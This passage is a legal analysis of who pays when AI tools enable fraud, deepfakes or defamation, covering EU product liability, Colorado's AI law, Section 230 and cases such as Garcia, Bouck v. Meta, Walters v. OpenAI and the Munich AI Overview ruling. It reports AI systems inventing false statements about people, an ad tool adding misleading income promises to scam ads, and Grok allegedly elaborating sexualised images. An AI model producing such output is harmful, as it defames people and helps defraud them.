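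Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case so that about 20 per cent of the fault would fall on the couple, 80 per cent on the fan and none on the company. The average answers in the second phase were close to this. In one group, 44 of 52 answers gave the company no fault. There was some disagreement about the couple, however. In another group, only 7 of 44 answers gave them between 1 and 20 per cent of the fault, and the other 37 gave them either none or more than 20 per cent.

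These results are weak evidence of how a jury would treat a company whose tool a scammer had used. The scammer was not a party, and participants could not assign him a share. The "user" was a fan who knew nothing of the scam. Participants also read that no evidence showed the AI tool had made the recording the scammer played, which gave them good reason to clear the company. To test the question directly, an experiment would need a scammer who used the tool himself, a safeguard the company had left out, and a place for the scammer on the verdict form.

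The participants also differed from a real jury in that all had at least a bachelor's degree and each decided alone after reading a paragraph, without hearing witnesses. The researchers gave them short statements about what each party could have done to prevent the harm, a question that lawyers in a real trial would dispute.

### Contracts between developers and deployers

In all four cases the same company had developed and deployed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues left out how a separate developer and deployer would divide the loss because they expect two businesses to settle that by contract. Businesses usually do this with an indemnity. If a voice-cloning website has to pay a target $80,000, the developer might have agreed to reimburse it, or the website might have agreed to cover any claim against the developer.

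An indemnity binds only the businesses that sign it. The target can still sue either company if the law allows, and the one that pays must then seek reimbursement from the other. A developer therefore gains little from the promise of a start-up with no assets. But if a large, solvent deployer promises to cover everything, the developer has much less financial reason to make the model safer. A better contract would make the indemnity depend on safeguards. The developer could cover the website's losses only if the website had checked that speakers consented, and the website could cover the developer's only if the model's watermark worked as promised.

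A small deployer may be unable to negotiate such a contract, however, if it has to accept a large developer's standard terms.

### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Colorado's new AI law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, instead of making them jointly and severally liable, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. The governor signed the law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have made both liable for any violation of law that resulted from the deployer's use of the system.

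The new rule applies only to claims under the state's discrimination laws in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision in a field such as employment, housing, lending, insurance or health care. A person who lost money to a voice-cloning scam could not use it.

The law's treatment of contracts could still be a model for laws on deception. It voids indemnities that would let a developer or deployer pass on liability for its own discrimination, so each company keeps a financial reason to prevent the harm it is responsible for.

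Colorado's limit on developers' liability would be a poor rule for fraud cases. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the developer is liable only when the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. That may be reasonable for software that ranks job applicants, since an employer might use it for something the developer never planned. In a fraud case it would nearly always excuse the developer, because no legitimate company intends its voice model to be used to impersonate people's children. The harder question is whether the developer should have designed the model with that foreseeable misuse in mind.

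## Product liability for developers

Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for harm that the defect causes. The most relevant kind of defect for AI is a *design defect*, a fault in the product's design, which claimants often prove by pointing to a safer design that was feasible at reasonable cost. The student's mother, who sent $20,000 to a man using a clone of her son's voice, could bring such a claim against the voice-cloning website, the developer whose model it rents, or both. She would have to show that the tool is a product with a defective design, that the company should have foreseen the misuse, that the defect caused her loss despite the man's crime, and that the law compensates losses like hers. She has an arguable case on the first three points, but the last would probably defeat her claim in both the European Union and the United States.

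### Whether an AI system is a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products and covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Anyone who develops a product counts as its manufacturer, and so does a business that puts its own name on another company's product. If a website sold a voice-cloning service built on another company's speech model, the website's operator would be the manufacturer of the service, and the model's developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the whole service defective, a victim could claim the full amount from either company. If the developer were based outside the EU, the victim could also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

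Under the directive, neither information nor the content of a media file counts as a product. The fake recording is not a defective product, so the mother would have to argue that the tool that made it was defective. Product and information are harder to separate when a chatbot misleads its own user. The user would argue that the system was defective, and the developer would reply that the complaint is about information.

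The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there will have difficulty using the new rules, because individuals cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Tools already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. A substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an older tool under the new rules. For example, adding voice cloning in 2027 to a website that only read text aloud would probably qualify, because it would give the tool a new purpose and create a new danger.

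American law is less settled. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property, but extends the term to other things that businesses distribute in a similar way. The best-known ruling on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenage boy who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbot characters. The company argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check and of a way to report problems. By the same reasoning, the lack of a consent check would be a defect in a voice-cloning app, whatever words the customer typed.

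The judge also let the case continue against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in integrating its models. A developer that rents out its model on standard terms does much less. The mother would have a better claim against such a developer if she could show that the model itself was defective.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent because the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. Developers also still dispute that chatbots are products. OpenAI gives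 this as one ground for asking a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### Whether the design was defective

American courts often apply a *risk-utility test*, under which a design is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. The test closely resembles the Hand formula for negligence, although lawyers call product liability strict. Under this test, the model in the earlier worked example would be defective without the developer's check, unless the check burdened honest customers too much or too many of the blocked scammers succeeded with another tool.

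The mother's strongest argument would be that the website lacked a consent check, because a court can easily understand that precaution and estimate its cost. It would be harder to argue that the website should have filtered out fraudulent scripts, since such a filter would also block legitimate ones.

In the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so the website could not escape liability just by telling customers not to impersonate anyone. The release of a better product does not prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can improve its consent check without conceding that the earlier version was faulty.

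Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This would hardly help a voice-cloning company, since the danger of impersonation is well known. A component maker has a more useful defence, because it is not liable if the defect lies in the design of the finished product. The developer could argue that the website chose to operate without a consent check. That would be convincing if the website had switched off a check the developer supplied, but less so if the model came with no means of checking consent.

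### Whether the company should have foreseen the misuse

American manufacturers, unlike developers under Colorado's AI law, generally have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Most courts also extend the duty to foreseeable victims who never bought the product, as Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) explain in *Deepfake Liability*, so the mother would not need to have been the website's customer. In *Garcia*, the judge held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk.

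Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the Florida gunman was planning. This is a good answer to the claim that a company should have warned somebody about one customer, but a poor answer to a claim about design, which depends on the kinds of misuse the company should have expected. A carmaker has to design for crashes without knowing who will crash. Voice-cloning companies can expect their tools to attract impersonators, and a consent check is an obvious safeguard. A general-purpose chatbot could be used in so many kinds of crime that it is less obvious which safeguard its maker should have added.

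Foreseeability is more doubtful in the EU. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. Another recital describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Fraud with a cloned voice is predictable but unlawful, so on a literal reading a developer could ignore it.

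That reading is probably too narrow. The phrase comes from a passage about products that obviously malfunction, such as an exploding glass bottle, and does not appear in the article that defines a defect. The directive also treats weak cybersecurity as a possible defect, which would make little sense if manufacturers could ignore all criminal behaviour. A developer might reply that a hacker attacks the product while a scammer uses it. European courts will have to decide whether that difference matters.

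### Whether the deceiver's crime breaks the causal chain

The website's operator would argue that the man caused the loss, and American courts often hold that a deliberate crime relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability. They make an exception when the earlier conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front door may be liable for a burglary, because the door's lock is there to keep burglars out. A consent check is meant to keep out people who want to use someone else's voice, so the exception should apply.

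Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues support the same conclusion by pointing out that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable if a child fires it. This comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because the child has not planned a crime. Actual gun law also gives their argument less support. A 2005 federal statute lets victims sue gunmakers over some design defects, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the court must treat that crime as the sole legal cause. The statute does not apply to AI, but it shows that a legislature can reverse the result courts would otherwise reach.

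The directive is much more favourable to victims on this point. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer would owe all of the loss that the directive covers, whereas under several liability it would pay only its own share. A court could reduce the award if the victim had been negligent.

The mother would also have to prove that this website's tool made the voice and that a safer design would have stopped the man. The directive helps claimants with proof in several ways:

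- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Failing to keep records that the law requires can count.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

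The company can try to rebut each presumption. A bigger problem is that these rules help only against a company the claimant has already identified. A claimant deceived by telephone usually has no recording, and the caller, who could have used any of dozens of tools, will not tell her which one he chose. She might find out only if the police seized his computer or traced his payments.

### Whether the law compensates money lost to a scam

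The directive allows compensation for three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. *Pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or damage, is not enough by itself for a claim. The mother's $20,000 loss is purely economic because she sent the money herself and nobody damaged anything she owned.

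If the call had left her with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, she could claim compensation from the manufacturer for her treatment and lost earnings, and for her suffering if national law allowed it. She would still be unlikely to recover the $20,000, because she lost it by believing the caller, not because she became ill. A company tricked into paying a false invoice could not claim at all, since the directive protects only natural persons.

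Product liability therefore leaves fraud losses almost entirely uncovered. The new rules on software, evidence and third parties would make a voice-cloning victim's claim much easier, but they do not cover the money she lost. They could help more when someone suffers psychiatric illness after a deepfake, or physical injury after an AI system gives false medical advice, if a court accepts that the fault lies in the system and not just in the information.

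The directive leaves other kinds of claim to national law, which varies widely between countries. French law generally lets people recover financial loss caused by someone else's carelessness. German law mostly limits such claims to particular situations, such as the breach of a statute that protects the victim. Victims in France and Germany who lose the same sum to scams using the same voice-cloning tool could therefore have different rights.

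The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make these national claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal probably made little difference to fraud victims, because voice-cloning tools are not normally high-risk systems under the AI Act and the proposal would have left each country to decide which losses its courts compensate.

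American courts reach a similar result through the *economic loss rule*. States apply it differently, but generally a person who suffers only financial loss cannot recover it through negligence or product liability. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected product liability claims over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income after a gas leak drove local residents from their homes. The rule does not generally bar fraud claims, so the mother could still sue the scammer, but it would protect the companies, which are the defendants she could actually find.

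The usual reasons for the rule do not fit her case well. The companies using the turbines could have negotiated in advance who would pay if the turbines failed, but she had no dealings with the website. The court in the gas case worried about claims without any clear limit. A voice scam normally has one target and a bank record of the exact sum. These are good arguments for an exception, and state courts have made exceptions before, but she would be asking a court to extend the law.

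Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues make a comparable argument about emotional harm, for which courts also restrict compensation. They point out that a sexual deepfake has an obvious victim, the person it depicts, so allowing her claim would not lead to unlimited claims by others. They are less careful about financial loss. They say carmakers are liable for defects even when the harm is purely economic, but buyers usually recover such losses through warranties or consumer statutes, which may give no rights to someone who never bought the product.

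Congress could create a new legal claim against developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow federal product liability suits against their developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a separate push by senators from both parties to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. Congress had not passed a law of this kind by early December 2026. Such a law would help fraud victims only if it covered purely financial harm.

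### The case for suing manufacturers over deepfakes

*Deepfake Liability* contains one of the most detailed proposals for applying product liability to the makers of generative AI. It concerns sexual deepfakes, many of which teenagers make of their classmates. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues see little point in suing the users who create the images, because they are too numerous, hard to identify and mostly unable to pay. A US statute, Section 230, strongly protects social networks that host the images. The manufacturers have money, know about the harm and can change the product for everyone at once. Courts could also hold them liable without new legislation, since American judges developed product liability law themselves.

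The proposal does not make manufacturers liable for every sexual deepfake. A safe tool, in the article's account, is one that nobody can use to make sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably. It should have two main features:

- *Traceability* means that investigators can connect an image to the person who made it, for example through a watermark and a registered account.
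- *Nonidentifiability* means that the tool does not produce sexual images of recognisable people. A company could let users create such images from written descriptions but not from an uploaded photograph.

Less dangerous uses would require less protection, so a person designing an avocado-shaped chair could remain anonymous. A company that met the standard would not be liable even if someone got around its safeguards and harmed a victim. This gives companies a clear target and partly addresses the worry that liability would make them block too much.

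A company that fell short would have to either compensate the victim or give up its profits. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest two ways to measure those profits. A court could take only what the company saved by omitting the safeguards, or everything it earned from the unsafe product. In the worked example, the developer saved $200,000 by omitting a check that would have prevented $600,000 of losses. If it had to repay only the $200,000, and only in the years when somebody sued successfully, it would still be better off without the check.

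The proposal relies heavily on *friction*, small obstacles that discourage casual misuse. A teenager may well stop if an image could be traced to him. A professional scammer hoping for $20,000 has much more reason to persist, and he can open an account with someone else's identity. Traceability would therefore deter fewer frauds than school deepfakes, though it could still help a victim prove which tool made the fake.

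Nonidentifiability would need more adaptation, because voice-cloning tools are made to copy recognisable voices. A rule against that would ban the product, including for people who have lost their own voice through illness. The closest equivalent is to require proof of the speaker's consent. In one respect, fraud is an easier case for liability than the political deepfakes that the article also discusses, because a scam has a particular victim. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that courts would recognise a duty of care for harm to democracy, because no particular person suffers it.

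### Objections about neutral tools, free speech and open models

The risk-utility test already accounts for developers' frequent objection that a neutral tool is not to blame for what its users do. OpenAI raises a form of this objection in the Florida cases, where it argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. Under the test, courts weigh a tool's honest uses and require only precautions worth their cost, so a voice-cloning service with sensible checks would not be defective merely because a criminal had used it. The objection is weakest when the company has added a feature that makes the harm easier, as xAI did when it gave Grok a mode for explicit images.

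Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues weaken their argument by claiming that manufacturers include no safety measures, because their article also describes Google's ban on explicit content and the records that Synthesia, a video company, keeps of every video made with its system. In most lawsuits, the parties would argue over whether the existing safeguards were good enough. That takes expert evidence and costs a lot of money, which will be difficult for a victim who has lost $20,000.

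The free-speech objection is more serious in the United States, where the First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures. In *Garcia*, the judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the issue could have returned later in the case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's constitutional analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. For example, when a family blamed video games and films for a school shooting, one appeal court held that the ideas in them were not products.

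Fraud is not protected speech, but a safeguard against it may also affect lawful speech. A requirement to verify consent before cloning a voice applies whatever the customer wants to say, so it is relatively easy to defend. It could still prevent a satirist from imitating a president, and a court might require an exception for parody. A duty to block certain scripts would be harder to defend, because the developer would have to judge what people say. The distinction in *Garcia* between an app and the ideas within it therefore gives claimants another reason to focus on how the tool verifies its customers.

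Open-weight models are the hardest case, because people who download them may remove the safeguards. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues offer three answers. Courts could hold the people who removed the safeguards liable, developers could release models under licences that forbid removal, and the technical skill needed would deter some misuse. But the need for skill would deter fewer people once someone shared an altered copy that anyone can run. The licence would not stop a scammer, yet under the proposal it would be enough to protect the developer. That is hard to reconcile with the article's view that manufacturers should guard against foreseeable harm, since the removal of safeguards is foreseeable.

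The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a speech model would not be liable for its defects, but a business that built the model into a paid service would be. A company that supplies a model in the course of its business is subject to the directive even if it charges nothing, and courts will have to decide when a free release is part of a business. A developer who uses the licence that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recommend could also lose the exclusion, because the directive describes open-source licences as allowing anyone to change the software freely. When a deceiver runs a volunteer's model on his own computer, the victim has no solvent manufacturer or deployer to sue.

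### Asato v. xAI

A case in London may test a developer's responsibility for design without relying on product liability. On 3 June 2026 Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, filed a High Court claim against xAI over sexualised images that users had made of her with Grok. They included a video showing her being drugged with chloroform and prepared for a sexual assault. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the claim the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates.

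Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She argues that the way the company built and trained Grok enabled it to produce such images. She does not have to show that Grok is a defective product, which would be harder because the new EU directive does not apply in Great Britain.

The company, now called SpaceXSI and part of Musk's SpaceX, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), it says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the remaining images as fictitious, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it argues, among other things, that it did not decide what users typed. Asato replies that the company admits to rewriting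 users' requests with graphic details of its own and publishing the results from an account it controls. If she is right, the company did much more than supply a tool.

The case is relevant to fraud only by analogy, because Asato does not need to show that anyone was deceived. Sexualised images humiliate and frighten people even when every viewer knows they are fake. The company's main privacy argument depends on the images being obviously artificial, so it would not help a voice-cloning website, because a cloned voice defrauds a parent only if it sounds real.

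Data protection law might still let fraud victims recover losses that product liability does not cover. In Britain, people can claim compensation for financial loss as well as distress when a company breaks the rules on personal data. The student could argue that the website had no right to process a recording of his voice. But the money was his mother's, and it is uncertain whether she could claim for a breach involving her son's data.

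Asato also wants a court order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to one. A similar order could forbid a website from cloning the student's voice without his consent, and he would not have to wait for another relative to lose money. But it would protect only him, and the website would need some way to recognise his voice when a stranger uploaded it.

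## The legal protection of online intermediaries

Many countries protect online intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's messages, from liability for what their users say. A company may have this defence regardless of how careful it was. Legislators designed the protection for message boards, web hosts and social networks. Some of these companies now offer AI tools that write advertisements and answer questions, and courts have had to decide whether the protection covers what those tools produce.

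### Why the law protects services that carry other people's words

A social network cannot check whether every post is true. If it had to pay damages for every lie its members told, it would block a lot of honest speech or close. Liability that begins only after a complaint creates a milder version of the same problem. The network loses almost nothing by removing a post but risks liability by keeping it, so a dishonest business could silence its critics by complaining about their posts.

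In 1995, a New York court created another problem when it treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous user's message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The message had accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy for defamation. An earlier ruling had spared a service that did not review what it carried, so services were safest from liability if they reviewed nothing. Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so a rule that made services delete such accusations for fear of liability would have helped a real fraudster.

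In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after someone tells the service that a post is false. There are exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property, but a service that ignores reports of an advertisement created by scammers will usually owe the victims nothing.

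### Protection that depends on knowledge or a deadline

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 offers weaker protection. A hosting service is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content or acts quickly once it finds out. A complaint counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful service to recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' content, so a service does not normally have to search every post for scams.

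The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, if that person did not consent to its publication. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act covers AI-generated images as well as real ones. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for requests, and the FTC enforces these requirements.

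A deadline avoids arguments about how quickly a service should have acted, but it suits complaints that are easy to judge. A platform can see that an image is sexual, and the person in it can say she never agreed to its publication, but finding out whether an investment advertisement is fraudulent may take weeks. The act does not cover such advertisements, even when they contain a deepfake.

### Who created the content

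A defendant that relies on Section 230 has to meet three conditions. It must provide or use an online service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information. AI mainly affects the third condition. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of it, so one advertisement can have two providers.

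The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), it held that a flat-sharing site had helped to develop allegedly discriminatory profiles by requiring members to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site remained protected for what members chose to write in an open comments box.

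If a scammer posts a promise to double people's money, Section 230 protects the social network that hosts the post because the network did not create it. Two federal appeals courts have extended this protection to algorithms that recommend users' content, but Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) notes that a third treated TikTok's recommendations as unprotected in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024).

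If the scammer instead uses the network's AI tool to improve an advertisement, the network's protection should depend on whether the tool added to the fraud, as it would by writing a new sentence about guaranteed returns but not by brightening a photograph. When a chatbot invents a refund policy in reply to an innocent question, nobody else has supplied the false statement, so the third condition seems to fail. Crowell & Moring nevertheless describe the treatment of generated summaries and advice as an open question.

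It is harder to say whether the law protects the voice-cloning website in the earlier example. The man typed the script, but the website's tool produced the son's voice, which is what deceived the mother. The website's operator could argue that the tool copies any voice a customer uploads and that the man chose whose voice to copy. The operator might also fail the second condition. A claim that it should have checked the speaker's consent concerns the design of its product, and courts sometimes allow design claims because these do not treat the company as a publisher.

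### The scam-advertisement cases

Three lawsuits against Meta in the federal court for northern California tested how far AI tools for advertisers affect the Section 230 defence. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta determined what the finished advertisements looked like and used generative AI to optimise them. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disputed the facts of Meta's role.

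The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for investment groups, joined WhatsApp chats and bought shares in a Chinese company that soon became nearly worthless. Some of the advertisements showed a fake endorsement by Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), the scammers allegedly used three Meta tools to produce at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisements. One tool chose the format and another recombined the advertiser's own pictures and text. The third, Advantage+ Creative, generated new text and images.

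On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg held that these allegations, if true, defeated the Section 230 defence. He cited a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about 10 per cent weekly returns. The tool added its own lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg reasoned that Meta created such language even if scammers supplied the idea. The plaintiffs would have had to prove at trial that the tool wrote false statements for these particular scammers.

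On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*. Two Florida financial advisers had complained that scammers used their likenesses to promote another stock. They argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, but did not allege that its AI had written them. Goldman quotes the judge's conclusion that their argument was "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The scammers alone had decided to use the advisers' likenesses and invent the endorsements.

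The difference between the rulings follows from the statute, but it is awkward for victims, who see only the finished advertisement and usually cannot tell whether the scammer or Meta's software wrote a particular line.

*Bouck* also shows how much a victim must prove when Section 230 does not bar the claim. In California, helping a fraud is unlawful only if the helper knows about that particular fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this knowledge because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. Meta replied that software did much of the reviewing, but he did not accept this as an excuse. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this reasoning penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. Congress tried to remove a similar penalty after the Prodigy case. Tushnet also asks how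 victims could reasonably have relied on advertisements that were so plainly absurd.

The negligence claim also survived, despite the economic loss rule, which would probably defeat the mother's claim against the voice-cloning website. Seeborg reasoned that the rule keeps contract and tort law apart and that Meta's contract with its users did not cover this conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts this reasoning, because California's highest court has applied the rule between parties who had no contract.

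In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* for a different reason. A 1998 federal statute bars most state-law class actions over false statements made in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. To overcome Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, but that argument made their case the kind of securities suit the statute bars. In July, another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

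The June ruling did not reject the March reasoning about AI, but it means no higher court will test that reasoning in that case. The 1998 statute generally would not block suits by individuals acting alone or by victims of a fake cryptocurrency exchange or a cloned voice. These plaintiffs could still use the argument from *Bouck*, though it does not bind other judges. Meta still tends to win when the scammers wrote the advertisement themselves. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge in Baltimore applied Section 230 to fraudsters' property advertisements.

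### Answers that a model writes

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in May 2025 without needing Section 230. The radio host Mark Walters had sued for defamation after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and the summary falsely accused him of embezzlement. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court rejected the claim on several grounds. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen warnings about it and did not believe the answer. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher, and he admitted suffering no actual damage.

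Someone who believed a false answer and lost money would have a better case on belief and damage, but would still find it difficult to prove carelessness. The court refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself, because that would amount to strict liability.

A regional court in Munich was much less willing to rely on the reader's caution. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, answered yes and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with other companies. On 28 May the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

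German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the overview was Google's own statement, so neither that rule nor the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts applied. The overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have checked it against those pages without contacting anyone. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue over a false but not obviously unlawful claim, since the websites had never made it.

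Google argued that users know they should verify AI answers and can follow the links. The court replied that the AI overview made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to check. This fits the evidence that labels on AI systems barely change how persuasive their answers are.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The publishers won an injunction, which German law grants without proof of fault, but no damages. The court also left open whether Google has a duty to check before it receives a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal and that it called the errors "specific and narrow".

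Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about AI summaries that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two decisions are compatible. The Berlin summaries largely matched the linked pages, and the legal question was whether Google had used the perfume maker's trademarks in its own advertising. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) reports that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a related case, so Germany's highest civil court may settle the matter.

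### Whether generative systems deserve the same protection

Defenders of AI companies argue that a generative tool is as neutral as a comments box. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the tool's output depends on what the user asks for and that it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Nobody can read every answer in advance. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating each answer as the company's own statement could make companies restrict their systems too much.

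These arguments are strongest when the user supplies the lie and the tool only translates or formats it, and weaker when the tool adds a false promise that the user never typed. A social network receives finished posts from its users, whereas an AI company designs and tests the system that writes the words and can filter an answer before anyone sees it. The Munich court's concern about victims with nobody to sue applies less directly to scams, because the scammer is legally liable, even if victims usually cannot reach him.

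A company that loses Section 230 protection is not automatically liable. Walters lost in a case where Section 230 played no part, and the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost after overcoming it. But a company can spend a great deal on lawyers before it wins. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, argue that the statute is valuable mainly because it ends weak cases early. They therefore criticise an August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit.

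A sensible rule would protect a company from liability for what users contributed to its AI tool's output and apply ordinary law to what the tool added. The company would be liable for a false claim its tool invented only if the victim could also prove carelessness or whatever else the law required. Requiring companies to keep records of what their tools changed would help, since victims could otherwise rarely prove whether the user or the tool wrote a claim.

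### What the rules encourage

Removal after notice works best for harm that lasts as long as the content stays online. An intimate image can hurt the person in it every day it remains up. A scam advertisement may find its victims within hours, and taking it down later does not return their money. Services may also ignore complaints. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects 2025 Reuters articles that describe internal Meta documents. According to the documents, a 2023 estimate found that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages each week, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them.

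These rules largely do not cover private communication. The cloned-voice call to the student's mother left no post for anyone to remove. In investment scams, a public advertisement often leads to a private chat where the persuasion takes place. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs later dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in encrypted WhatsApp groups. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta called that concession "fatal" when it asked the judge to dismiss the amended case. Since Meta cannot read encrypted messages in transit, the advertisement is the better place to intervene.

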